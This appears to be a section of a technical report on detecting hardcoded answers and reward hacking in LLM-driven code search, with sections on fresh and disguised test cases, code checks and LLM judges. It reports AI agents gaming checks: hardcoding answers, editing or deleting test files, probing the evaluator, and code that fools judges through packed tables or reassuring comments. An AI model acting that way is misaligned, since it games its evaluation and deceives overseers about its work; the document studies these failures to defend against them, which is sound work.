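To avoid these problems, the user can freeze the program before picking a random seed and generating the cases. The model's training data, the prompt and the feedback cannot have contained that particular selection. The 59-case calculation applies here because it assumes a single program fixed in advance.

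A lookup table can still pass if there are few possible cases. If the generator picks *n* between 1 and 50 and the search has already used 40 of those values, about 80% of the newly generated cases will be repeats. The user should discard the repeats, or choose a wider range if too few cases remain.

Some tasks have no generator for new cases. New mathematics competition questions appear only at the next competition, and a data centre's future traffic can't be recorded until it arrives. For these tasks, the best test uses data recorded after the program was finished.

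Fresh cases do not expose a program that exploits a flaw in the scoring. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards. In early runs, it sometimes found prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing response as a success. These prompts would have been scored as successes on any fresh request too. The researchers fixed this by counting a missing response as a failure.

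### Larger or different inputs

Fresh cases from the same generator leave out the same kinds of input as the scored cases. If the generator for the tiling problem produces only square numbers, the formula that rounds down will pass every fresh case. A stronger test uses inputs on which a shortcut and a correct program are likely to differ, such as numbers just above a square, sizes far beyond the scored range, or lists in which every item is the same. This test catches lookup tables, as fresh cases do, and also catches many rules that work only on the original generator's inputs.

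When the correct answer for a large input is unknown, the user can check properties of the output, such as whether any tiles overlap, and compare its quality with a proved bound. A program can also fail for reasons other than hardcoding, such as running out of time or receiving an input outside the range its users claim it handles. Because testers choose these inputs to make the program fail, the share of failures does not estimate the error rate on ordinary inputs.

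A search for counterexamples can go further, as it did in an AlphaEvolve project described in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026). A singularity is a point where a geometric shape has a defect, such as a sharp tip or a self-crossing. Mathematicians try to remove singularities by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which assigns each stage a value that keeps falling but can't fall forever. No general ranking function is known in four or more dimensions for the kind of arithmetic in this project.

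Bérczi built a simplified simulation of the process. Each candidate program received 26 numbers describing the current stage and returned a rank. If the rank was a list of values, the evaluator compared them in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. The best rank so far had to improve at least once in every five steps. After about a day, AlphaEvolve had a function with five whole-number components that met this condition on all 71 test singularities.

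GPT-5.2 Pro then found a singularity outside the benchmark on which the function failed:

*z*³ + *x*¹² + *y*⁶ + *w*⁹*y*⁴ + *x*⁹*y*⁸*w*¹⁰ = 0

The second component of the rank fell early to 915 and later rose to 999. The third and fourth components improved, but components are compared in order, so the rise in the second outweighed those improvements. Five steps passed without a new best rank.

Bérczi expanded the benchmark to 100 cases by adding this counterexample and other difficult cases, then restarted the search from the function that had failed. About four hours later, AlphaEvolve had a new function with no failures on the 100 cases. This fixed the known fault, but the counterexample could no longer serve as an independent test because it had guided the search. The same was true of the other cases, so the perfect score on 100 has the same weakness as a perfect score on 71. Bérczi therefore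 presents the general claim as a conjecture supported only by finite evidence.

The failure looks like overfitting. The published formulas combine the 26 numbers and have no branches for particular singularities.

### The same case in disguise

Many problems have symmetries, which are changes to the input that leave the problem essentially the same. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, rotating the map or listing the cities in a different order does not change the length of the shortest tour. The user can therefore disguise a seen case and run the program again:

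```python
def worst_score(program, cities, copies=5):
    return min(score(program, disguise(cities)) for _ in range(copies))
```

A lookup table keyed on a map's coordinates has no entries for the disguised versions, so it fails on them even though the program has seen the underlying cases before. A new map may be harder than the original, but a disguised one is exactly as hard, so a large drop in the score on disguised maps can't be due to harder cases.

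In Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, this test is part of the score throughout the search. One task was to reconstruct a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, from a deck of cards. Each card shows the graph with one point removed, without saying which point is which. If all the cards kept the original order of the points, a program could simply match them by position. The evaluator therefore relabels every card at random, makes five such versions *D*₁, …, *D*₅ of each deck, and gives candidate *H* its worst result:

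score(*H*) = min { *s*(*H*, *D*₁), *s*(*H*, *D*₂), …, *s*(*H*, *D*₅) }

Here *s* is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the reconstructed graph matches the cards. A program that scores 1 on four versions and 0 on the fifth has an average of 0.8 but a worst score of 0. If a program depends on the labels and succeeds on half of all relabellings, it has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

AlphaEvolve found a program that reconstructed all 1,420 test graphs of one type, and another that reconstructed all 896 of a second type. Both succeeded on all five versions of every graph, which shows that they did not depend on the labels. Because the same benchmarks had guided the search, the results do not show how the programs would perform on new graphs.

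Bérczi used another disguise to prevent memorisation. A Latin square is a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, and each square has a sign, plus or minus. The programs had to change a square into one with the opposite sign, using a change that restores the original when applied twice. In the third experiment, the evaluator first rearranged the rows, columns and symbols, which does not affect the sign for the even sizes tested. The evolved program changed the sign for 98% of 8 × 8 squares and for all squares in the four larger sizes. In the first experiment, which had no disguise, the rate fell to 75% for the largest squares. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the disguise may not have caused the improvement.

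A more elaborate lookup table can still work on disguised cases. Rotating a map does not change the distances between cities, so a program could recognise the map from its sorted list of distances and adapt a stored tour to the new order. If the disguise is always the same, a program can also memorise the disguised version. Some problems cannot be disguised. The input to the tiling problem, for example, is a single number, and any other number would pose a different problem.

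Programs without hardcoded answers can fail as well. A heuristic that breaks ties by taking the first city in the list may find a worse tour when the order changes. Taking the worst of five results penalises this, which is useful if the user wants a program that doesn't depend on the order. It also makes each evaluation take five times as much computation.

### Running the same input twice

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve users, recommends running an evolved function twice on the same input and checking that the outputs are identical. This test is meant to catch programs whose output depends on something besides the input, such as random numbers, the clock or earlier calls. A lookup table passes because it returns the same stored answer every time.

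Bérczi's ranking project needed a check of this kind. In the first few runs, some functions exploited signals that tracked how long the process had been running. One such signal was the number of exceptional divisors, the pieces of geometry created by the blow-ups. A function that returned minus this number would fall with each new divisor, whatever the singularity. It would satisfy the evaluator even on fresh cases, but would be useless to a mathematician because it doesn't measure whether the process is making progress.

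The evaluator now calls each function twice on the same 26 numbers and rejects the function if the answers differ. This catches a function that keeps its own count of calls, but not one that reads the count from its input, because both calls receive the same count. Bérczi therefore also restricted the input to properties of the current stage.

Even those properties contain some history. One is the sum of the multiplicities of the exceptional divisors at the current point, and a component of the final ranking function falls as this sum rises. Bérczi considers this legitimate because exceptional divisors also carry the history of the process in established methods. A repeated-input test can't determine which information a program may use, so someone who understands the problem has to decide.

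Caches need a different version of the test, because a program that saved its first output will return the same output the second time and pass. The second run may be suspiciously fast, though, so the user can run each input in a new process, where the cache is empty, and compare the times. Changing the order of the cases also helps. If an evaluator always presents five cases in the same order, a program can count its calls and return the third stored answer on the third call without reading the input.

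The strict form of the test also rejects legitimate programs that use random numbers, as many good optimisation methods do, because their results vary slightly between runs. For these programs, the user can compare the quality of the outputs over several runs instead of requiring identical ones. In the combinatorics study, one group of experiments ran each case three times with different seeds and counted it as solved if at least two runs succeeded. This standard is lenient, since a program that succeeds on 60% of runs would pass a case 65% of the time, compared with 8% if it had to succeed five times out of five.

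### Running time

Google Cloud also advises users to check how long the evaluation takes: "If it finishes in microseconds, it probably hard-coded the answer." Fetching a stored tour of 50 cities takes almost no computation compared with finding a good one.

The check raises false alarms whenever a legitimate solution is also quick to compute. The correct tiling formula needs one square root and a little arithmetic, so it typically finishes in under a microsecond, just like the table. The block-stacking formula is similarly fast for small stacks. Searches often aim to find short formulas like these, so the check can flag their best results. In search mode, it can also flag programs that print a stored object, which are fast but legitimate.

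Most of the programs that the check flags could be legitimate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates store their answers and all 10 finish in microseconds, as do 10% of the other 990. The check then flags 109 programs, and only 9% of them store answers. Google Cloud gives no error rates, and the real figures must vary greatly between tasks. The word "probably" is justified only for tasks that no program could finish so quickly without stored answers.

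The timing check also misses many stored answers. A program can run a long search, ignore the result and return the stored answer. If it stores answers for two cases out of five and computes the rest, its total time may look normal. If the evaluator starts a new Python process for each case, the start-up time can hide the difference between a lookup that takes microseconds and a computation that takes milliseconds. Tuned constants do not make a program suspiciously fast.

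Comparing running times is more informative than setting a fixed threshold. A general algorithm should take about as long on a fresh case as on a seen case of the same size and kind. A program that looks up the seen cases and computes the others will be much faster on the seen ones. A program also deserves a closer look if it takes as long on 50 cities as on 200 when the known methods take far longer on 200.

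None of this should affect the score. If the evaluator penalised fast programs, it would also penalise good formulas, and the search would favour lookup tables that add a delay before returning an answer.

### Fixed seeds or new cases

Google Cloud recommends deterministic evaluation with fixed random seeds, so that every candidate faces the same cases. This makes comparisons between programs more reliable. Suppose a program's tour length varies from map to map with a standard deviation of 4%, while the difference between two programs on the same map has a standard deviation of 1%. One program is truly 1% better, and the evaluator compares averages over five maps. If each program gets its own five maps, the worse one will appear better about 35% of the time. If they share the maps, this happens about 1% of the time. To be as reliable with separate maps, the evaluator would need 160 for each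 program.

If the test cases never change, a search can eventually memorise them or tune its programs to them. A random seed that the model can see is especially risky, because a program can use it to regenerate all the cases and store their answers. Google Cloud partly addresses this by advising users to keep the scoring code in a file the model can't see and to validate the winning programs on held-out data.

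| Arrangement | Can stored answers still score during the search? | Effect on noise | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cases with a hidden seed | Yes, if the search learns them from feedback | None | None |
| New shared cases each generation, with old programs re-run | Only by luck, if the user draws the cases after the model writes the candidates | Comparisons stay fair, but scores shift between generations | One run for each surviving program |
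| New shared cases each generation, with scores relative to one reference program | Only by luck, on the same condition | Comparisons between generations are less exact | One run per generation |
| Fixed cases, then a final check on fresh ones | Yes, but the final check exposes them | None during the search | One larger test for each finalist |

Hiding the seed costs nothing and stops a program from regenerating the cases, but a search can still learn about them from its scores.

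If the evaluator draws new cases in each generation, programs have no fixed set of answers to hardcode. The evaluator has to draw the cases after the model writes a batch of candidates, so that they are new to every candidate. It then runs the whole batch on the same cases, so comparisons within the batch are as reliable as with a fixed seed.

New programs are hard to compare with older ones when the test cases change. An old program may have received an easy set, and if its score stays in the database, it may remain a parent indefinitely. Re-running the old programs on the new cases solves this. With 15 survivors and batches of 100 candidates, re-running adds 15% to the number of runs, but if the search writes one candidate at a time, each round needs 16 runs instead of one.

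Running one reference program on every new set of cases and recording how much better or worse each candidate does than the reference takes less computation. In the example with the maps, this would put two programs from different generations in the wrong order about 6% of the time, which is worse than the 1% for shared maps but much better than 35%. Lucky scores would still stay in the database because this method doesn't re-run old programs.

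Where a problem has symmetries, a good compromise is to keep the same underlying cases, so that they are equally hard in every generation, and change their labels each time. Bérczi's graph experiments used random relabellings in this way. They also replayed cases that programs had failed in earlier generations, so that a program couldn't succeed merely because the hard cases didn't come up. However, the search can adapt to the replayed cases because they recur.

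No published experiment seems to compare these arrangements directly. The nearest evidence is from Bérczi's work on a problem about rearranging sets of vectors. One run drew all its cases from a fixed pool of 12 vectors, while another created a new random pool for each case and used held-out seeds. Both runs produced programs that solved every case, but the average score was slightly lower with the random pools, at 1.08 instead of 1.11 on ordinary cases and 1.05 instead of 1.07 on deliberately difficult ones. The two runs evolved different programs, so the drop may reflect harder cases, chance or less overfitting.

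The best choice depends largely on how much time and money an evaluation takes. If a run takes a fraction of a second, the user can draw new cases in every generation and re-run the survivors. Testing a scaffold usually costs $1 to $10 because the scaffold calls a language model many times. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that one published search tested about 50 scaffolds over 30 generations for $300, or $6 each. Re-running 15 survivors in every generation would have added 450 tests and about $2,700. For such a search, it makes more sense to keep the cases fixed and hidden and spend the money on a larger final check of a few finalists.

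A check at the end of a search can't recover the time spent improving a shortcut. Users can lose less time by running a short search first. Kramár and colleagues did this, then looked at measures that AlphaEvolve was not optimising and fixed the evaluator before starting a longer run.

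## Detection by reading the program

A user can also look for stored answers in the code itself, without new test cases. A script can search for long lists of numbers, measure the program's length, or change one constant and check what breaks. A language model can read the whole program and judge whether it does the task. Reading can also expose shortcuts that new test cases miss because the shortcuts work on every input.

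### Checks on the syntax tree

Before Python runs a program, it parses the text into a syntax tree. Each node of the tree is one element of the code, such as a number, a list, a comparison or a function call. Python's `ast` module lets other programs search this tree. The short checker below flags any list or dictionary with eight or more constants and any comparison involving a seen input.

```python
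import ast

def flags(source, seen):
    found = []
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        constants = {x.value for x in ast.walk(node) if isinstance(x, ast.Constant)}
        count = sum(isinstance(x, ast.Constant) for x in ast.walk(node))
        if isinstance(node, (ast.List, ast.Tuple, ast.Dict)) and count >= 8:
            found.append("large literal")
        if isinstance(node, ast.Compare) and seen & constants:
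            found.append("branch on a seen input")
    return found
```

For the tiling problem, the seen inputs are 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36. The checker correctly flags this lookup table, which has ten constants:

```python
def tiles(n):
    return {4: 5, 9: 12, 16: 21, 25: 32, 36: 45}.get(n, 0)
```

It would also flag a program with the branch `if n == 25`. But it wrongly flags this function, which gives the day of the year:

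```python
DAYS = [31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31]
def day_of_year(month, day):
    return sum(DAYS[:month - 1]) + day
```

The checker flags the list because it has twelve constants, but the function gives the correct answer for every date outside a leap year. Raising the limit to 13 would stop the checker from flagging the list, but it would also let the tiling table through. The comparison rule can also flag legitimate code, because seen inputs are often small numbers that appear in code for other reasons. If 4 is one of the seen inputs, the checker flags `if len(queue) > 4`.

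A table can also pass both rules if the program stores it as arithmetic:

```python
def tiles(n):
    return 4532211205 // 100 ** (isqrt(n) - 2) % 100
```

The long number contains the five answers as pairs of digits, from right to left: 05, 12, 21, 32, 45. The rest of the line uses the whole part of √*n* to pick the correct pair. The checker finds nothing because the line contains no list or comparison. A rule against very long numbers would catch this version but not one that writes the number as `(67321 ** 2 + 94164)`, and every new rule leaves other ways to write the same table.

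Searching a program's syntax tree is still more reliable than searching its text, because the tree leaves out comments. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) describes a filter for generated statistical programs that can inflate their own scores. The filter penalised eight programs. A text search flagged five of them only because they mentioned a suspect function, `pm.Potential`, in a comment, and a checker that analysed the structure of the code caught the other three. A text search like this can help a user choose which programs to read, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting programs automatically.

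### Forbidden functions and frozen code

Some checks can reject a program because a legitimate program doesn't need what they forbid. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to search the syntax tree for `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and `setattr`, and to give no score to a program that uses any of them. A program that searches the call stack for its evaluator, as one did on the Cloudcast task, would normally need `inspect` or `sys`. The list includes `getattr` because a program can use it to reach a forbidden function by a name it builds at runtime.

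The list does not include `open`, so a program could still read answers from a file. Listing what a program may use is safer than listing what it may not. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, allowed their evolved programs only two libraries, `numpy` and `math`. But `numpy` has its own functions for reading files, so the evaluator should also block disk access.

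These checks don't catch an ordinary lookup table, which needs no special functions. They can also miss leaks. When Peng and colleagues audited their 90 packing and scheduling runs, they found no program that inspected its surroundings or started another process. The two agents that got values out through error messages used ordinary exceptions, which a list of forbidden functions would normally allow.

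Google Cloud also recommends checking that the code outside the evolve block is unchanged. The markers around the block are only comments, so a language model can ignore them. In a long run described in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, an edit changed the locked code at iteration 1264. The paper recommends that the software applying the edits reject any that change code outside the block.

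Other checks require a program to contain certain code, but the program can include that code without using it. A gate in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) rejects GPU programs that define no kernel of their own, leave all the computation to a standard library, or alter the timing functions. But *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports programs that defined a kernel and never called it, and others that ran one and ignored its output. The researchers caught such programs by tracing which code could run and using an LLM judge.

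### Program size

Lookup tables grow with the number of cases, so a user can run the search with 5, 50 and 500 cases and compare the sizes of the best programs. The table below gives these sizes for three tiling programs scored on the perfect squares from 4 upwards. Character counts exclude spaces, and each name, number, operation, call and dictionary in the syntax tree counts as one node.

| Cases | Formula | Dictionary | Answers packed into one number |
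|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 characters, 11 nodes | 31 characters, 13 nodes | 33 characters, 11 nodes |
| 50 | 19 characters, 11 nodes | 426 characters, 103 nodes | 227 characters, 11 nodes |
| 500 | 19 characters, 11 nodes | 6,101 characters, 1,003 nodes | 3,031 characters, 11 nodes |

Neither the node count nor the character count is very informative with five cases. With 500, both reveal the dictionary, but only the character count reveals the packed number, because a number with 3,000 digits is still one node. Long variable names and comments raise the character count without storing any answers, but they don't affect the node count, so it makes sense to use both.

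Repetitive code and repeated long names add little to a program's compressed length, because a compressor such as gzip replaces repeated passages with short references. Digits with no pattern shrink by a little over half at most, since each is stored as an 8-bit character but carries about 3.3 bits of information. A packed table therefore still grows with the number of cases. Compressed length is not useful for very small programs, because gzip adds at least 18 bytes, which is almost the length of the tiling formula.

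Measuring only the constants is probably better in a program of several hundred lines, where a table adds little to the total. But growth alone does not prove that a program contains a table. In the mathematical runs recorded by Pelleriti and colleagues, the best program typically had 1.33 times as many lines and 1.70 times as many numeric constants as the starting program. The number of cases had not changed, and many of these runs were searching for a single object, where stored numbers are legitimate.

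### Changing one constant at a time

A more direct test is to change a constant, run the program again and see which cases break. Suppose the seen cases are 4, 7, 9, 16 and 25, and the search produces this program:

```python
def tiles(n):
    if n == 7:
        return 10
    return n + 2 * isqrt(n) - 3
```

It passes all five cases. The general rule is correct only for perfect squares, and the branch supplies the answer for 7.

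| Change | Seen cases that break |
|---|---|
| 7 becomes 8 | 7 |
| 10 becomes 11 | 7 |
| 2 becomes 3 | 4, 9, 16, 25 |
| 3 becomes 4 | 4, 9, 16, 25 |

A constant that affects only one case is suspect. Each constant in the branch affects one case, while the constants in the general rule affect every case that uses it. Checking which answers change when a constant is altered also works on the packed number. Adding 1 to it changes only the answer for *n* = 4, and adding 100 changes only the answer for *n* = 9. Replacing it with zero would break all five cases and make it look like part of a general rule, so small changes are more informative than deletion.

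Some legitimate constants also affect only one case. A leap-year program needs the number 400, because 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. If 2000 is the only seen case divisible by 400, changing that constant breaks only that case. The user can then try other inputs that should depend on the constant, such as 1600 and 2400, whereas the branch for *n* = 7 has no other inputs to try.

The test can miss stored answers too. If a program stores an answer in two places and falls back on the second copy, changing either copy may not break anything. Tuned constants usually affect many cases slightly, so they are hard to spot. The test also needs one extra evaluation per constant, which takes little time for a short heuristic but a lot for a program with hundreds of constants and a slow evaluator.

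### How much of a gain comes from constants

Pelleriti and colleagues used a related test to measure how much of an evolved program's score comes from its constants. They first had a language model label every edit in EvoTrace with one or more of nine types: hyperparameter tuning (changing numeric settings), local refinement, architectural change, composition, efficiency, bug fix, external dependency, pruning and refactoring. One of the team then labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers. Agreement was good, with an average κ of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of the 200 edits.

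Tuning was the most common label, but other edits were more likely to raise the score. Adding or removing a software library had the strongest association with improvement, with an odds ratio of 3.58. However, only 104 edits had this label, and it was the only one on which the model and the researcher did not agree well. Architectural changes had an odds ratio of 1.55 across 1,075 edits. The labels can't be used to find lookup tables because none of the nine means "stores an answer", and an edit that added a branch for one seen case would probably count as composition or local refinement.

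For the tuning probe, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of mathematical runs. A language model chose up to eight constants in each program and proposed a range for each constant. An optimiser then tried 24 combinations of values, leaving the rest of the code unchanged. The first eight combinations were random, and the optimiser used the earlier results to choose the other 16. The score improved for 22 programs, stayed the same for 8 and got worse for 6.

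The researchers also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final best program from the same run, and 13 were at least as good. In one extreme case, on the Heilbronn triangle problem, 100 rounds of evolution reached 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of the run reached 0.886. Much of the progress late in these runs could therefore have come from adjusting numbers rather than from new algorithms.

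That is different from memorising answers, and the probe would probably miss a lookup table. Its instructions exclude array sizes, constants that belong to the problem, and any number that appears more than once in the code. It is also limited to eight constants, so it could not cover a long table.

A search can fit its programs to the seen cases more easily if it can read the evaluator's code. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, ran searches for signal-processing programs with and without this access. Across three search set-ups, access raised scores by an average of 0.093 on the seen cases but only 0.009 on new types of signal. With the researchers' own system, programs scored 0.803 on the seen cases and 0.721 on the new signals when the search had access, compared with 0.733 and 0.741 when it did not.

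### An LLM judge inside the search

A language model may be able to judge whether a constant is reasonable for the task, which rules and size measures can't do. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, uses a separate LLM agent to read the code of every candidate that passes evaluation and judge whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper then bars flagged programs from becoming parents.

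The study tested Vesper on packing 26 circles, with two runs for each set-up and 40 million tokens per run. The judge was always gpt-5.1-codex-mini, a cheap model. In half of the set-ups, the agents writing programs could consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Judge | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
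| gpt-5.2-codex | No | No | 452 | n/a | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | No | 742 | n/a | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | No | 110 | n/a | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | No | 90 | n/a | 2.63598 |

The judge kept absurd scores out. Without it, the stronger model's runs reported scores above 10 billion, when the best known packing scores about 2.636. The paper's conclusion that the judge improved the stronger model's search holds only for these raw scores. After the researchers excluded scores above 3, the runs without a judge had done as well or better. For the weaker model, the judge flagged nothing, so it can only have used up tokens. The paper attributes the lower scores to this token use, but the judge reduced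 the number of programs by less than 10%, and with two runs per set-up the difference could easily be chance.

Nobody checked the judge's verdicts against human ones, so its rates of false alarms and missed exploits are unknown. The task is also a poor test for hardcoding, because a stored list of circles is a legitimate answer. A one-line rule that rejects scores above 3 would have removed the most obvious exploits without a judge. Nobody has tested whether the judge can recognise a lookup table or keep exploits out of a search for a general program.

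### Judges compared with held-out tests

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared judges with other detectors on programs that could hardcode answers. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, the test cases and the script that ran them. The agent could read or change any of these files. They withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

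In nine problems, the tests were wrong or rejected some valid answers. In one of them, any pair of numbers with a certain property should have been correct, but for one input the tests accepted only (20250126, 1). Hardcoding was far more common on these nine problems.

| Agent | Hardcoded, 145 sound problems | Hardcoded, 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
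| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% |

The models are well out of date, and the figures in the last column represent only four, three and two programs. The researchers separately counted heuristics, such as a program that solves small inputs by brute force and prints 0 for large ones because 0 is usually right. Claude Code submitted heuristics for 20.7% of the sound problems.

The study used held-out tests, LLM judges and a check for edited test files. A person then reviewed the programs that any of these had flagged. The detectors often disagreed:

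- Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were cheating and three were heuristics, but the other four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. On the sound problems, GPT-5 as judge correctly cleared the honest ones.
- Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the tests covered the problem poorly. Only reading the code could expose them.
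- Some programs with hardcoded answers failed even the visible tests, because the agent had stored only a few. A user who inspects only successful programs would never see them.
- The edit check caught Gemini changing the test script, but the solution it submitted was correct under the original script. Gemini also deleted the test files five times after passing, which gained it nothing.
- GPT-5 missed two cases of cheating on faulty problems. The judges could not see the tests, so code that reproduced a wrong expected answer looked like an honest mistake.

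Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests add little. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors as judges, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But the judges' results cover only 12 confirmed cases of cheating among 308 submissions, and the rates above imply that about four of those cases were on sound problems. People also reviewed few of the programs that no detector had flagged, so some cheating may have gone unnoticed.

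### Later tests of LLM judges

Larger studies from 2026 are less favourable to judges. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested them on 517 synthetic transcripts of coding sessions, 249 of them honest. It measured performance by F1 score, which falls with both missed cheats and false alarms. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each transcript alone and 63% when it compared several. The judges struggled most with shortcuts that looked normal as code and were wrong only in the context of the task.

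Code search produces many programs for the same task, so comparing candidates would be easy. However, the comparison worked better when more of the transcripts were honest. If a shortcut has filled most of the archive, the judge has few honest programs to compare it with, so judging should probably start in the first round.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), four judges read 1,577 coding samples. They caught 67% to 87% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 3.5% to 11.1% of the honest samples. The best judge, Kimi K2.5, caught 87% and wrongly flagged 4.7%. The judges may do slightly worse on other samples, because the researchers used these same samples to choose the judges' instructions and thresholds.

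Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates and 1% of them cheat. At Kimi K2.5's rates, the judge would flag 87 cheats and about 465 honest programs, so only 16% of its flags would be correct. That may be acceptable in a search, because losing 5% of honest candidates rarely matters much. Missed cheats are a bigger problem because selection can spread them. If the judge has an independent 13% chance of missing each variant of a shortcut, it will miss at least one of ten variants 75% of the time.

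A second judge can reduce errors. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examined 3,810 successful runs by coding agents. Fixed rules flagged suspicious evidence, then a judge read every run, flagged or not. A second judge argued for the opposite verdict, whether the first had called the run honest or cheating, and another model settled disagreements. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs. They agreed with each other on 31, and the system matched them on all of those. Those were presumably the easier cases, and the study gives no accuracy figure for the other eight.

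### Misleading comments and obscure code

Comments in a program can mislead a model that judges the code by reading it. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether six models could tell correct programs from incorrect ones in five languages, before and after edits that did not change what the programs did. GPT-4o recognised 63.1% of incorrect Python programs, but only 51.0% when the code began with a comment saying "correct code". For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Java, the same comment reduced the rate from 84.8% to 65.5%. Asking the models to write test cases first did not solve the problem.

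These models are old, and their task was to spot wrong answers rather than cheating. But *ALIBI* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that review code for security. The most effective comments made plausible claims about things outside the visible code, which the reviewing model couldn't check. Warning the model gave limited protection, while removing the comments before the review helped substantially. A judge that sees the source can at least compare the comments with the code, as *The Deception Delta* (2026) points out.

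Stripping comments is easy in Python, since parsing a program and printing the tree as code leaves them out, but the user has to delete documentation strings separately. Replacing variable names could make detection harder. When Moon and colleagues replaced the names with random letters, GPT-4o recognised only 55.4% of the incorrect Python programs.

Obscure code is harder to clean up. For example, a judge might not recognise that `(67321 ** 2 + 94164)` contains five tiling answers. Selection could make this worse. If flagged programs can't become parents, the search favours shortcuts the judge doesn't understand, even if the code wasn't written to hide them.

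Combining a judge with held-out cases best answers this objection. The packed table fails on a fresh 49 × 49 grid, however confusing its code or reassuring its comments. A program that under-reports its memory passes on fresh cases, but a judge may detect the false figure. The EvilGenie results support using both when they cover different weaknesses, since the judges cleared legitimate programs that had failed a held-out test, and reading the programs exposed heuristics that had passed every held-out test.

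Siboni and colleagues audited 174 evolved programs for controlling a steel-rolling mill, using checks on the code, mathematical proofs and automatically generated tests. All 174 satisfied the key safety properties, but the program with the best score stalled under operating conditions outside the range used in the search. The audit had not required that the program keep making progress, and only running the program revealed the fault.

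Some recent evaluations combine test results with a reading of the code. *KernelBench-Verified* runs GPU kernels on hidden tests, then has two models read the code and consider whether it is correct for arbitrary inputs. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents use planted shortcuts, the judges see the final program together with its scores on public and held-out data. A large gap between the two scores gives the judges reason to look for a stored answer or an overtuned rule.

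Combining the judge with held-out cases helps more when they miss different programs. If the judge misses 13% of shortcuts and the held-out cases miss 20%, both would miss only 2.6% if their errors were independent. If every shortcut the judge missed also passed the held-out cases, both would miss 13%, and the held-out cases would add nothing. Both could miss an obscure rule that exploits a pattern in how the test cases are generated, because the rule works on every generated case and its purpose is hard to see in the code.

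## Instructions that forbid lookup tables, and the rules that enforce them

A user can tell the language model not to store answers, and can also set up the evaluator so that stored answers don't raise the score. The instruction is quick to write, but a search sends the model hundreds or thousands of requests and keeps the programs that score best, so one reply that ignores the instruction can spoil a run.

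### Wordings in published prompts

The sample prompts that come with code-search tools tend to ask for correctness in general terms. The default system message in ShinkaEvolve's *Automated Scientific Evolution* asks the model to "Improve the program while preserving correctness". OpenEvolve's documentation has a more detailed example for GPU kernels, which lists what the model may optimise and, under the heading "MUST NOT CHANGE", what it must leave alone, including the function's signature and "Overall algorithm correctness".

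Neither wording clearly rules out a lookup table. If the model judges correctness by the score, a table that passes every seen case looks correct.

*config.yaml*, a settings file for an OpenEvolve example, contains a prompt for an algorithm "to pass all the test cases". The algorithm must find the smallest number of letters to add to a string so that it contains the letters a to z in order. The prompt gives two strings with their answers, 3 and 20. A general program would find the longest sequence of letters that already appears in alphabetical order and subtract its length from 26. A program with one branch for each sample string would be useless on any other string, but the prompt has no rule against it.

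Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* recommends "explicit instructions detailing what NOT to do", along with the key constraints and the reasons for them. AlphaEvolve includes these instructions in every request to the model. If programs keep breaking a constraint, the guide suggests adding a sentence like "Solutions violating constraint X are invalid regardless of score."

For the tiling problem, a full version might read:

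```text
Write a function that returns the smallest number of tiles for any n.
Do not store answers for particular grid sizes, or write branches for single sizes.
You may use a table if it has an entry for every value the program could look up.
Programs that break these rules are invalid regardless of score.
```

The first line states a goal that the score doesn't measure. A table and the correct formula score the same on the seen cases, so the prompt is the model's only evidence that the user cares about other sizes. The last line is needed because the model could otherwise reasonably assume that the highest score wins. The middle lines give an LLM judge specific things to check, since "Does this branch apply to only one grid size?" is much easier to answer than "Is this cheating?"

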